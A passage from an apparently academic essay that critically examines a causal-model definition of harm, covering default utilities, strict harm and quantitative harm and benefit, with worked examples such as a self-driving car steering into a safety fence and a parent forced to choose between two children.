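Beckers and colleagues treat this as two questions for the modeller. Let *P* be 0 if Veronica does not pull Betty out and 1 if she pulls her out and breaks her arm. The first question is whether to include a third value, *P* = 2, for a rescue without injury. If the modeller includes it, the second question is where to set the default. Suppose Betty's utility is 0 if she drowns, 0.8 if she survives with a broken arm and 1 if she survives unhurt.

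| Available values of *P* | *d* = 1 (unhurt) | *d* = 0.8 (alive, arm broken) | *d* = 0 (drowned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| 0, 1 and 2 | Harm | No harm | No harm |

If *P* can only be 0 or 1, the only alternative is that Betty drowns, so H2 fails whatever the default is. If *P* can also be 2, H2 holds and the verdict depends on the default. A witness or a lifeguard might help to settle whether Veronica could have rescued Betty without injury, since that depends at least partly on the river and Veronica's strength, but they could not settle where the default lies.

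Beckers and colleagues consider it quite defensible to set the default at the utility of drowning, since Betty would presumably care only about getting out alive in any way possible. But this default is too low, because if *d* is 0, no outcome is below it and nothing in this context can harm Betty. H1 would fail even if Veronica had stood on the bank and held her under. A default of 0.8 fits their reason better, because the rescue then doesn't count as a harm but drowning still can.

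They could reply that *d* depends on context and would be higher if Veronica were trying to drown Betty. But then the default would depend on the act we are judging, and Richens and colleagues argue, when discussing another example, that it should not.

### Can the default deliver any verdict?

Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general recipe for choosing *d*, because many factors can bear on it. They add that, as far as they know, nobody had discussed guidelines for choosing default values. The natural objection is that we can get any verdict we like by choosing a suitable default. Richens and colleagues come close to this objection in *Counterfactual harm*, where they write that some cases need a default that is hard to interpret or choose in advance, "beyond selecting whatever default utility gives the desired solution". *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal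 Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) likewise describes the default as "stipulated".

The objection is too strong, because a modeller can use the default to block a finding of harm but not to create one without a causal basis. H2 does not depend on *d*, so if H2 fails, the event is not a harm under any default. Taking pill A is therefore harmless whatever we think Barney was entitled to. If H2 holds, the yes-or-no verdict depends only on whether *d* is above the person's actual utility.

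The modeller also has to use the same default for everyone in a context, which is why a default could not distinguish the professor from the assistant who took the pens. The same problem arises if a neighbour forgets a promise to water the plants and a stranger also walks past without watering them. Both omissions are but-for causes of the plants' death, so H2 holds for both. The neighbour and the stranger both harmed the owner if we set the default at living plants, and neither did if we set it at dead plants. Most people would say that only the neighbour harmed the owner, but no value of *d* gives that result.

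Here we have too little freedom in setting the default, rather than too much. Oddly, if we set it at living plants because of the neighbour's promise, the stranger's inaction also becomes harmful, even though the stranger knows nothing about the promise. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality could distinguish the neighbour from the stranger, since keeping a promise is more normal than watering a stranger's garden. But the ranking is part of the theory of causation, and the definition of harm does not use it.

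Justin Klocksiem draws the distinction elsewhere, between there being harm and someone having done harm. He proposed this to save the counterfactual account from cases like the golf clubs. It would let us say that the owner suffered a harm but only the neighbour did it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this approach in *Doing Harm*.

Richens and colleagues use the shared default to argue against the definition. In their version of the golf-club case, a thief named Eve robs Robin, but would have left him alone if he had been holding a club. To count the robbery as a harm, we have to set the default above Robin's utility after it. But then Batman also harmed Robin by keeping the clubs, even though he had no obligation to give them to Robin and knew nothing about Eve. Richens and colleagues think that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

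Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict. They argue that causing Robin to lack golf clubs is very different from causing Eve to rob him, and that calling something harmful is morally neutral, since forest fires also harm people and we don't blame the fires. The same reply would apply to the stranger who walked past the plants. It is consistent, but it loses some of the golf-club example's appeal, because many people who deny that Batman harmed Robin are probably thinking about what Batman owed him.

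A similar dispute concerns a theft. Bob has a dollar, Alice steals from him, and Eve, out of pity, replaces what he lost. Bob has a dollar again, so if the default is having a dollar, H1 fails and the theft did not harm him. The theft would count as harm only if the default were above one dollar, and Richens and colleagues ask why Bob should expect more than he had. Beckers and colleagues again accept the result and say that calling the theft harmful confuses harm with blame. In both cases they could have avoided criticism by choosing a more convenient default, but they kept the natural one.

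Richens and colleagues also see the default as a return to older accounts that define harm as causing an intrinsically bad state. In their example, a thief steals half of someone's lottery winnings. Having half a jackpot isn't bad, but the thief still harmed the winner. This would refute a definition with one fixed threshold for everybody, but the default utility can vary with the context, so we can set it at the full jackpot once someone has won. We lack a rule for when winning something raises the default.

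### Disagreement about the default

Beckers and colleagues regard the freedom to choose *d* as an advantage. They say that people disagree about harm and that the definition shows what the disagreement is about. Their main example is a doctor who euthanises a patient in great pain. Some people think this harms the patient and others do not, which they treat as a dispute about the appropriate default.

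This works only if both sides agree that some alternative would have been better for the patient. Suppose the doctor's only alternative was to let the patient live on in pain, and the patient's utility is 0.2 if alive in pain and 0.3 if dead. The alternative is worse, so H2 fails and the euthanasia is not a harm, whatever the default. Someone who still thinks it harmed the patient has to dispute the utilities, perhaps by holding that even a painful life is better than death.

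Now suppose that good palliative care was available and would have given the patient a utility of 0.6. H2 then holds, so whether the doctor harmed the patient depends on the default. Someone who sets the default at the utility of a comfortable life will say that the doctor did, while someone who sets it at 0.3 or lower will disagree. Two people could also disagree because only one believes that the care was available. A dispute about euthanasia may therefore concern the utilities, the available alternatives or the default, and the definition helps by separating these.

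Beckers and colleagues also use the default to represent the dispute over the missed brain tumour. The family can set the default at the patient's survival. But the hospital's argument fits H2 better, because it concerns which alternatives we should compare with the death. If the hospital instead argued for a default as low as death, nothing could have harmed this patient in that context, not even a surgeon's fatal mistake.

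### Could a rule fix the default?

Philosophers have proposed fixed baselines for harm, which we can test as rules for choosing *d*. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends the view that an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off than before. Zhou does not commit to a theory of causation, so we could use Halpern's and set *d* to the person's utility just before the event.

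This gives the right result when Robin has no claim to golf clubs. But the American waiter who gets no tip from Batman and the caddy who gets no clubs are no worse off than before, so the view wrongly implies that neither is harmed. It also has to deal with cases like that of Bamm-Bamm, whose mother stops his recovery. Zhou argues that the supposedly fatal objections to the view fail. The view also concerns harm in some respect rather than overall, so Veronica can harm Betty with respect to her arm while saving her life. The packed outcome variable does not make that distinction, because the whole outcome gets a single utility.

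Daniel Immerman has proposed a different baseline, on which doing something harms a person if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025), a critique of the proposal, notes that Immerman does not commit to a specific meaning of "had done nothing". On a natural reading, Batman does nothing to Robin when he keeps the clubs, so the result is again right. But the neighbour who forgets the plants also does nothing, so this baseline would seem to clear the neighbour too. Both rules remove the need for judgement, but they miss harm in cases where someone had a legitimate claim to more.

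*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives a looser rule. It adopts the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition as a way to write harm into the safety specification of an AI system, and describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility in the situation. This fits the examples of tips and golf clubs, but a patient with an incurable disease does not expect to be healthy, and Beckers and colleagues set the default at health anyway. The rule has a worse problem if "normal" means what usually happens. A prisoner whose guards beat him every day can expect another beating, so the next one would not harm him. We could say that the beatings are not normal because they are wrong, but then we need a moral judgement to set the default.

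The lack of a rule matters most where people need a definite answer. Alastair Norcross holds that whether an act harmed someone depends on the conversational context. *Some Acts Really Harm* objects that a definite answer is critical for many purposes, including tort law. Beckers and colleagues' definition is less exposed to this objection than Norcross's view, because "context" in a causal model means the background facts and not the conversation. The waiter's default can differ between New York and a European city without depending on who is talking. But Beckers and colleagues also allow that reasonable people may choose different defaults for the same case, and then the definition yields a definite answer only after someone has chosen a default.

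Critics object on philosophical and ethical grounds to measuring a medical treatment's harm against the default action of withholding it. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, set this criticism aside and refer readers to the Beckers–Chockler–Halpern papers for an in-depth discussion. Those papers define harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action, but a doctor must still decide whether that level is full health, the usual result of the treatment or mere survival.

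## Harm that prevents something worse

An event can meet H1 and H2 even though it prevented something worse. In an example from Carlson, someone punches a man who would otherwise have been hit with a baseball bat and injured more badly. The counterfactual comparative account implies that the punch benefited him, which many people would find plainly false. Still, this punch seems different from one that prevents nothing, and Beckers and colleagues add a third condition to distinguish the two.

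### Condition H3

Suppose that *X* = *x* harms a person, and that H2 holds for the alternative *x′*. Now set *X* to *x′* without holding any other variable fixed, and call the resulting outcome *o″*. The event strictly harms the person if, in addition to H1 and H2,

- H3. *u*(*O* = *o*) ≤ *u*(*O* = *o″*).

The better outcome *o′* in H2 may occur only if we hold some other variables fixed. The outcome *o″* in H3 is what would really have happened under the alternative, and H3 fails if this outcome is worse than the actual one. At least one *x′* must satisfy all three conditions. Beckers and colleagues keep H3 out of the definition of harm itself because they expect intuitions about these cases to differ.

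Batman's heart attack was a strict harm. Without it the cannonball would have killed him, so *o″* is also death, and H3 holds because 0 ≤ 0. Beckers and colleagues also describe a military drone that cannot tell a refugee camp from the nearby camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, and it bombs the refugees. The rebels would have killed them anyway, so this is again a strict harm. But if one refugee survives the bombing with an injury, H3 fails for her because the rebels would have killed her. The bombing is then a harm to her, but not a strict harm.

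### The car and the safety fence

The main example of harm without strict harm involves a self-driving car. Bob is travelling on a highway when his car detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in 8 seconds. The system could alert Bob, but its built-in standard allows a driver 10 seconds to react, so it steers into the safety fence instead and injures him. A collision would have injured him much more severely.

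Someone may be held responsible for Bob's injury. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission have recommended that manufacturers, not drivers, be legally responsible when self-driving cars crash.

The model has five variables:

- *C* is 1 if there is a stationary car ahead.
- *F* is 1 if the system steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing.
- *FH* is 1 if Bob's car hits the fence.
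- *CH* is 1 if Bob's car hits the stationary car.
- *O* is Bob's outcome, which also serves as his utility: 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the car.

The equations are *F* = *C*, *FH* = *F*, and *CH* = *C* ∧ ¬*FH*. The default is that Bob is unhurt, so *d* = 1.

| Change to the model | *FH* | *CH* | *O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
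| *F* ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *F* ← 0, *CH* ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *C* ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because Bob is unhurt if we set *F* to 0 and hold *CH* at its actual value of 0. So steering into the fence harmed Bob. But if we set *F* to 0 and hold nothing fixed, *O* is 0, which is worse than 0.5. H3 therefore fails, and the harm is not strict.

The last row shows that the stationary car's being there did strictly harm Bob, since he would have been unhurt without it.

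Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that any harm occurs in an essentially identical case, which they call "Many Threats". They think Bontly's account agrees with them, because hitting the fence rather than not hitting it does not cause a mild injury rather than none. In 2022, Beckers and colleagues replied that this reasoning was impossible to reconstruct without a definition of causation. In the 2024 version, they say that there is contrastive causation here, as the third row of the table shows. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Carlson and colleagues could accept that hitting the fence was not a strict harm and say that by "harm" they meant strict harm.

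### A third option for the car

Bob does not accept that hitting the fence was the best the system could do. He claims that if the system had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back after passing the stationary car. We represent this by giving *F* a third value, 2, for alerting him. If Bob is right about his driving, setting *F* to 2 gives *O* = 1 with nothing held fixed. H3 then holds for this alternative, so the system strictly harmed him.

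Beckers and colleagues conclude that Bob and the manufacturer use different ranges for *F*. That is only part of the dispute, because the manufacturer could allow the third value and still deny that an alert would have helped.

| Values of *F* | *O* if the system had alerted Bob | Harm? | Strict harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Not in the model | Yes | No |
| 0, 1 and 2, and Bob reacts in time | 1 | Yes | Yes |
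| 0, 1 and 2, but Bob reacts too late | 0 | Yes | No |

Whether Bob could have reacted within 8 seconds is a factual question that tests in a driving simulator might help to answer. It is harder to decide whether to include the alert at all. The manufacturer could say that we should judge the system only by the two actions it was able to take in such emergencies, but then manufacturers could avoid findings of strict harm by building cars with fewer options. If the question is whether the manufacturer harmed Bob, the range should surely include what a competent designer could have provided.

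*Some Acts Really Harm* reports Alastair Norcross's view that the fundamental facts about harm only compare an act with particular alternatives. He would say that hitting the fence was better for Bob than doing nothing and perhaps worse than an alert, and that there is no further fact to find. Beckers and colleagues do give an overall verdict, because a single suitable alternative is enough for strict harm, but they can do so only after someone has fixed the range of *F*.

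### When harm and strict harm come apart

Beckers and colleagues list three conditions for an event to be a harm but not a strict harm relative to an alternative:

- causation and but-for causation come apart, so that *o′* and *o″* are different outcomes;
- *O* has at least three possible values;
- *u*(*o″*) < *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*).

The inequality alone is enough, since three different utilities require three different outcomes. Beckers and colleagues call such cases quite rare. In *Quantifying Harm*, they ignore H3 for ease of exposition, although they note that one could define an amount of strict harm by setting it to 0 whenever H3 fails. For the car, the amount is positive if H3 is ignored and zero if it is applied.

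These cases may not be so rare in medicine. Suppose a surgeon amputates an infected leg, and the infection would otherwise have killed the patient. If the model has a variable for the infection killing the patient, we can undo the amputation and hold this variable at "no". The patient then survives and keeps the leg. With good health as the default, the amputation is a harm but not a strict harm, for the same reason as in the fence example. If we leave the variable out, undoing the amputation leads to death, so H2 fails and the amputation is not a harm.

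This complicates Beckers and colleagues' verdict that a successful operation is harmless even if it gives only temporary relief. If the operation has any bad effect, such as pain or a scar, a model with a variable for the death it prevented can imply that it harmed the patient. They could reply that the harm was not strict, but that would make H3 matter more than they suggest.

Beckers and colleagues also point out that, when an event is a harm but not a strict harm relative to an alternative, the alternative would have been a strict harm. If Bob's car had done nothing, his utility would have been 0, which is below the default, and steering into the fence would have raised it to 0.5 with nothing held fixed. All three conditions hold, so doing nothing would have strictly harmed him. They think this gives the manufacturer a sensible argument that the harm was justified.

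### The Joker and the Riddler

The argument is less convincing when a villain makes it. In Johansson and Risberg's basic tear-gas case, the Joker would otherwise have sprayed both of Batman's eyes, but he can't use the argument because he could also have left Batman alone. H3 holds relative to that alternative, so he strictly harmed Batman.

In another version by Carlson and colleagues, the Joker sprays gas in one of Batman's eyes but has too little for both. The Riddler is standing by with his own can and decides not to spray the other eye. If Batman had not had gas in exactly one eye, that would have been because the Riddler had sprayed the other. But if the Joker had not sprayed, the Riddler would have left Batman alone.

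Let *J* be 1 if the Joker sprays, let *R* be 1 if the Riddler does, and let *O* be the number of eyes with gas in them. Beckers and colleagues show that the Joker harmed Batman by setting *J* to 0 and holding *R* at 0, which gives *O* = 0. But we don't need to hold *R* fixed, because the Riddler wouldn't have sprayed even if the Joker hadn't. The Joker's spraying is therefore a but-for cause of the sore eye and a strict harm. The case is difficult only for accounts based on what would have happened without the *state* of having gas in exactly one eye.

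Beckers and colleagues also say that, without the Joker's action, the Riddler would have sprayed both eyes. That makes it a different case, with a different verdict on strict harm.

| If the Joker had not sprayed | *J* ← 0 | *J* ← 0, *R* ← 0 | Harm? | Strict harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Riddler leaves Batman alone | No eyes | No eyes | Yes | Yes |
| The Riddler sprays both eyes | Two eyes | No eyes | Yes | No |

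In the second story, the Joker can use the manufacturer's argument. If he had left Batman alone, Batman would have had gas in both eyes, so leaving him alone would have been a strict harm. This follows from the definition, but it hardly justifies spraying him, especially if the Joker knew nothing of the Riddler's plans. *Counterfactual harm* makes a similar point with a thief and a mercy killer whose acts have the same causal structure. H3 covers whether the alternative would have been worse for the victim, but not whether that was the reason for the act.

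### Ties and the comparative account

Strict harm is close to harm on the counterfactual comparative account. For a given alternative *x′*, if the actual outcome *o* is below the default, both depend on how *o* compares with *o″*, the outcome that would have happened under *x′*.

| Under the alternative, the person would have been | Comparative account | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better off | Harm | Strict harm |
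| Worse off | No harm | No strict harm |
| Equally well off | No harm | Strict harm if H2 holds |

If the person would have been better off under the alternative, *o″* serves as the better outcome in H2, and H3 also holds. If the person would have been worse off, H3 fails. So, leaving aside the default, the two accounts can disagree about an alternative only when it would have left the person's utility unchanged.

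Because of these ties, H3 does not imply H2. Batman would have been dead even without the cannonball that hit him after he died, so H3 holds, but the cannonball did not cause his death, so H2 fails. With the heart attack, both conditions hold even though removing it would not have made him any better off. Richens and colleagues overlook the ties when they write in *Counterfactual harm* that H3 implies H2, and that strict harm is therefore essentially their own measure with a default utility added and the worst result taken over all possible default actions.

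Batman's heart attack is a tie in which the outcome would have been the same, and the verdict of strict harm seems right there. It seems wrong in another case from Johansson and Risberg. A hundred fans queue to cure Batman of a disease, but only one of them can give him a pill. Each of the first ninety-nine pills would leave him moderately well off. The hundredth also tastes of strawberries and would leave him slightly better off. The first fan gives him her pill. If she hadn't, the second would have given him hers, and so on down the queue.

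If we undo the first fan's action and hold fixed that the next ninety-eight fans gave him nothing, the hundredth fan gives him the strawberry pill, so H2 holds. In reality the second fan would have given him an equally good pill, so H3 holds too. Only the default can prevent a verdict of strict harm. We can reasonably set the default at the level of an ordinary cure, since nobody is entitled to a strawberry pill.

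Suppose instead that the hundredth pill is a complete cure and the others are partial ones. Beckers and colleagues normally set a patient's default at good health, so Batman's partial cure falls below the default. Under their definition, the first fan then strictly harmed him by giving him the best treatment she had. The comparative account avoids this result.

### A choice between two children

Beckers and colleagues give their own example of a tie, in which the outcome would have been different but no better. A parent must choose which of two children will live. If *X* = 1, the first child lives and the second dies, and if *X* = 2, the reverse happens. *L*₁ and *L*₂ represent whether each child lives. The parent's utility is 1 if both children live, 0.5 if only one lives and 0 if neither does, and the default utility *d* is 1.

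The parent chooses the first child. Switching to *X* = 2 would have saved the second child instead, an outcome with the same utility of 0.5, so the parent is not harmed on the comparative account. But if we switch to *X* = 2 and hold *L*₁ at its actual value of 1, both children live. H2 therefore holds, and H3 holds because 0.5 ≤ 0.5. So the choice strictly harmed the parent, and by symmetry the other choice would have too.

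The verdict concerns only the parent. If we use the utilities of the child who died, the choice was a strict harm on either account, because that child would otherwise have lived. The verdict also does not imply that the parent did anything wrong, since Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral. They present the result as another case where a better theory of causation improves on the comparative account.

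This verdict is hard to see as an improvement. The parent has suffered a terrible loss, but we can attribute it to whoever forced the choice. Both children would have lived without that person, so forcing the choice is a strict harm on the ordinary but-for test. In Batman's case, by contrast, nothing else in the story harmed him if the heart attack did not. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with what Beckers and colleagues say about the operation that gives only temporary relief, since no choice open to the parent would have led to a better outcome.

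The calculation also seems to break their rule against intervening on parts of an outcome. The outcome here is which children live, and *L*₁ is one part of it. If we follow the rule, there is nothing to hold fixed, so H2 fails and the choice did not harm the parent. We could restore the verdict of harm by adding an earlier variable, such as whether a guard releases the first child, and holding that fixed instead, but then the verdict depends on whether the model includes the guard.

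Changing H3 would not solve the problem neatly. If we required *o″* to be strictly better than *o*, the parent's choice would no longer be a strict harm, but neither would Batman's heart attack. We could instead count a tie as strict harm only if the outcome would have been exactly the same. Batman's heart attack would then be a strict harm and the parent's choice would not, but the fan who gave Batman a partial cure would still have strictly harmed him, because the next fan would have given him the same partial cure.

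A different test for causation may not help the parent either. Beckers's recent definition lets us delete the arrow from the choice to the first child's fate. If the parent then chooses the second child, the first might live as well, so we can still compare what happened with the better outcome.

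## The amount of harm in a single known situation

The conditions so far determine only whether an event harmed someone. This is little help in choosing between two options that would both do harm, so Beckers and colleagues extend the definition to amounts of harm. They begin with one person in one known context, where there are no probabilities to consider.

### The formula

Suppose that *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* actually happen, and that *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x′* causes *O* = *o* rather than *O* = *o′*. The quantitative harm relative to this contrast is

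max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*)).

The quantitative harm of the event is the largest such amount over all contrasts that pass the causal test, or 0 if none pass.

The formula subtracts the actual utility from the default utility or the utility of the contrast outcome, whichever is lower. A negative result counts as 0, so saving someone from a worse outcome is not negative harm.

The default utility caps the amount of harm. Suppose Robin, the caddy who can expect clubs that would give him a utility of 0.6, gets none and is left with a utility of 0.5. Batman could have given him a superb set with a utility of 0.9. The harm is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, not 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because Robin had no claim to the superb set.

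The best attainable utility also limits the amount of harm. Suppose a patient with an incurable disease would have had a utility of 0.4 after a successful operation, but the surgeon makes a mistake and the patient dies, with a utility of 0. Even if the default utility is 1, for full health, the mistake caused only 0.4 of harm, because no operation could have given the patient a utility above 0.4. Beckers and colleagues' rough description of the amount as the difference between the actual utility and the default is therefore accurate only when the default is attainable.

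The amount is positive exactly when there is harm under the yes-or-no definition. The lower of *d* and *u*(*o′*) exceeds *u*(*o*) exactly when both do. H1 requires *d* to exceed *u*(*o*), and H2 requires *u*(*o′*) to exceed *u*(*o*) for a contrast that has passed the causal test.

A better contrast outcome never gives a smaller amount of harm, so we only need to find the best one that passes. The amounts for some of the earlier cases are as follows.

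| Event | *u*(*o*) | Best contrast | *d* | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman has a heart attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Batman gives his caddy no clubs (no superb set available) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Barney takes pill A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Barney does not take pill B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Veronica breaks Betty's arm when she could have avoided it | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The exact level of the default now matters, whereas the yes-or-no verdict depended only on whether the default was above the actual utility. Lowering Robin's default from 0.6 to 0.55 halves the harm. Raising it to 0.9 changes nothing, because ordinary clubs would still have given him only 0.6. So a modeller can make a harm look smaller by choosing a low default, but no default can raise the amount above *u*(*o′*) − *u*(*o*) for the best contrast.

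Measuring the amount of harm also requires more information about utilities. To decide whether there was harm at all, we only need to know how the outcomes and the default rank. To say that Barney's mistake did five times as much harm as Batman's stinginess, we need to know how far apart the outcomes are, on a scale that allows comparison between two people.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues call this quantity the "max harm", because it compares the event with the best alternative under the most favourable choice of frozen variables. They object to using it everywhere, but accept that it is probably the right measure in some situations, such as when a doctor can observe everything that determines how a patient will respond and so may be expected to choose the best treatment. We assume here that the context is known, so their objection has less force than it will under uncertainty.

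### The size of a tip

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the formula with a restaurant bill of $100. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, and a 20% tip is customary, so *d* = 0.2. Alice has only $5 in her wallet, the restaurant accepts only cash tips, and there is no cash machine nearby.

If Alice gives all $5 in her wallet, she does not harm the waiter, even though he is well below the default, because she could not have given him more. If she gives $1, the best contrast is a tip of $5, and the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30 in her wallet, the best contrast would be a tip of $30, but the default would cap the comparison at 0.2.

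| Tip | Harm with $5 in the wallet | Harm with $30 in the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| $5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| $10 | Not possible | 0.10 |
| $20 | Not possible | 0 |
| $30 | Not possible | 0 |

To maximise the waiter's utility, Alice would have to give him everything she had, but to minimise harm she can stop at $20. The formula ranks all tips from $20 to $30 equally, so she can choose among them on other grounds, including what else she would like to do with the money. Minimising harm is closer to what we normally ask of people, since a customer who leaves a 20% tip has done enough.

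The definition caps the utility of the contrast outcome at *d* and then subtracts *u*(*o*). In their appendix on this definition, Richens and colleagues print the formula as max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*) − *u*(*o*))), which caps the difference instead. With $30 in the wallet, a $20 tip would then do 0.1 of harm, and Alice would have to give everything after all. This seems to be a slip, because they use the correct form in an example of their own.

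We can explain the rest of the waiter's loss when Alice had only $5 with a slightly larger model. Let *T* be the tip she means to leave and *W* the cash in her wallet, and let the waiter receive the smaller of the two. Suppose *T* = 20 and *W* = 5. Increasing *T* makes no difference, so her choice of tip did no harm. But increasing *W* to 30 gives the waiter $20, so her having only $5 harmed him by 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. If we think she should have brought more cash, this is the event to criticise.

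When no other facts need to be held fixed, as in these examples, the harm of an option is how far it falls short of the best available option or the default, whichever is lower. Minimising harm then means choosing the best option if every option is below the default, and otherwise choosing any option that reaches the default. Someone who minimises harm may pass up a better option for one that reaches the default, but never chooses an option below the default when a better one is available.

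### A car that minimises harm

This guarantee can fail when we hold other facts fixed, as we did in the example where Bob's car steers into the safety fence. Beckers and colleagues leave H3 out of the amount of harm, and in such cases the omission makes a difference. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses only their formula and their published equations for the car.

As before, Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, and the default utility is 1. To compare the two actions, we treat each in turn as the one that actually happens, replacing the equation *F* = *C* with *F* = 1 for hitting the fence and *F* = 0 for doing nothing.

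- If the system steers into the fence, the best contrast is again that Bob is unhurt, which we reach by holding *CH* at 0. The harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- If the system does nothing, Bob's car hits the stationary car, so *CH* = 1. Switching *F* to 1 puts him into the fence, with a utility of 0.5. We cannot reach the outcome in which he is unhurt, because we may now hold *CH* only at 1, and holding *FH* at 0 just leaves him in the collision. The harm is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

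The two actions therefore get the same score, although one injures Bob much more severely. Now suppose the fence is a little harder and hitting it gives him a utility of 0.4.

| | Fence worth 0.5 | Fence worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of hitting the fence | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Harm of hitting the stationary car | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Strict harm of hitting the fence | 0 | 0 |
| Strict harm of hitting the stationary car | 0.5 | 0.4 |

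With the harder fence, a system that minimised quantitative harm would drive Bob into the stationary car. It would do so whenever the utility of hitting the fence is below the midpoint between the utility of hitting the car and that of being unhurt.

This is because the formula compares hitting the fence with Bob being unhurt, which was never going to happen, but compares the collision with hitting the fence. Making the fence harder therefore increases the harm of hitting it and reduces the harm of the collision, because the alternative to the collision is now worse for Bob.

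We could avoid the result by removing *CH* from the model, since the fence would then do no harm and the collision would still do 0.4. But *CH* has the same role as the variable for the cannonball killing Batman, and without that variable the definition implies that his heart attack did not harm him.

The strict version, which sets the amount to 0 whenever H3 fails, gives the right answer. H3 fails for the fence but holds for the collision, so a system that minimised strict harm would hit the fence, however hard the fence was, as long as that was better than the collision.

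So H3 matters, at least if we want to use the measure to choose actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* leaves H3 out of its version of the definition. A specification that forbade harm under that version would rule out both of the car's options, while one that forbade only strict harm would allow the fence.

The strict version doesn't specify how to apply H3 when there are more than two options. Suppose that alerting Bob would have given him a utility of 0.55, whatever else we held fixed, and that hitting the fence gives him 0.5. H3 holds relative to the alert but not relative to doing nothing. If we apply H3 to each alternative separately, the strict harm of hitting the fence is 0.05. If we only ask whether H3 holds for some alternative and then use the full amount, the harm is 0.5. The first reading makes more sense, because the definition of strict harm requires a single alternative to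 meet all three conditions.

### Ties again

Under the strict version, the minimiser can still count as causing harm, because H3 also holds when the alternative would have been equally bad. In the earlier example of the parent who must choose which of two children will live, suppose the parent can also refuse to choose, in which case both children die. The parent's utility is 1 if both live and 0 if neither does, and we assume it is 0.4 if one lives.

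If the parent chooses the first child, we can switch the choice to the second while holding fixed that the first lives, as Beckers and colleagues do. Both children then live, which has a utility of 1 rather than 0.4, so the harm is 0.6. This harm is strict because actually choosing the second child would have been no worse for the parent. If the parent refuses, neither child lives, so we can hold fixed only deaths. In the best contrast, one child lives, so the strict harm is 0.4, and a parent who minimised strict harm would refuse and let both children die.

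The rule against intervening on parts of an outcome would block this calculation unless the model includes the guard who releases the first child.

Another solution would be to count only alternatives that would really have left the person better off. The best available option would then always score 0. But in the drone example, where rebels will kill all the refugees if the drone does not, bombing the refugees and leaving them alone would both score 0 because they die either way, so this version gives no reason to prefer either option. With the original formula, bombing them does 1 unit of harm and leaving them alone does none, which is surely the right ranking.

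It might be best to compare options first by what would really have happened, and to use the original formula only to break ties. The car would then hit the fence, the parent would save one of the children, and the drone would not bomb the camp.

### Benefit and the default interval

Counting benefits as well as harms might solve the car's problem, since the fence saved Bob from something worse, depending on how benefit is defined. Most authors define benefit as the mirror image of harm, but Beckers and colleagues do not think this is always appropriate.

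In their quantitative work, they replace the single default with an interval from a lower end *d*₁ to an upper end *d*₂. An outcome can be a harm only if its utility is below *d*₁ and a benefit only if its utility is above *d*₂. Anything in between is neither. The formula for harm stays the same, with *d*₁ in place of *d*. Benefit works the other way round, so the amount relative to a contrast is

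max(0, *u*(*o*) − max(*d*₂, *u*(*o′*))),

and we again take the largest amount over the contrasts that pass the causal test.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give the example of a child's birthday party where guests are expected to bring a suitable gift costing $15 to $20. A guest who brings nothing, or a worse gift, harms the child. A guest who brings an especially expensive gift benefits the child, and one who brings a gift in the expected range does neither.

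Suppose the child's utility is the price of the gift in dollars divided by 100, so that *d*₁ = 0.15 and *d*₂ = 0.20, and that the guest could spend anything from nothing to $30. A $10 gift then does 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 of harm, and a $30 gift gives 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 of benefit. The child is 0.20 better off with the $30 gift than with the $10 one, but the harm and benefit add up to only 0.15. The remaining 0.05 is the width of the interval between *d*₁ and *d*₂, which neither amount includes.

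If we set both ends of the default interval at 0.15, the $10 gift still does 0.05 of harm and the $30 gift now gives 0.15 of benefit, which together make up the whole 0.20 difference in utility between the gifts. *Counterfactual harm* balances the two amounts similarly, because it measures harm and benefit from the same baseline. With an interval, part of a difference in utility can count as neither. A guest who spends $20 instead of $15 makes the child better off without reducing harm or adding benefit.

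This seems right for birthday presents, where nobody tracks gains and losses within the normal range. Beckers and colleagues go further and suggest that cost-benefit analysis, which usually uses the same default for harm and benefit, may need reconsidering. But if a policy moved many people from the bottom of the acceptable range to the top, an analyst who counted only harms and benefits would see no reason to adopt it.

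The definition of benefit has a more serious problem when the default is full health, as it usually is in their medical examples. The upper end, *d*₂, cannot be below the lower end, *d*₁, so if *d*₁ is 1, *d*₂ is at least 1. Barney's partial cure is then not a benefit, because 0.5 is not above 1. Even a complete cure would not be a benefit, since it would only bring him up to the default. Likewise, if we set Betty's default at being alive and unhurt, Veronica did not benefit her by saving her life.

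With a lower default, treatments could count as benefits. If both ends of the default were 0.5, a complete cure would be a benefit of 0.5 to a patient who would otherwise have had a utility of 0, and withholding it would do 0.5 of harm. But the only obvious reason to set a patient's default halfway to health is that it gives the answer we want.

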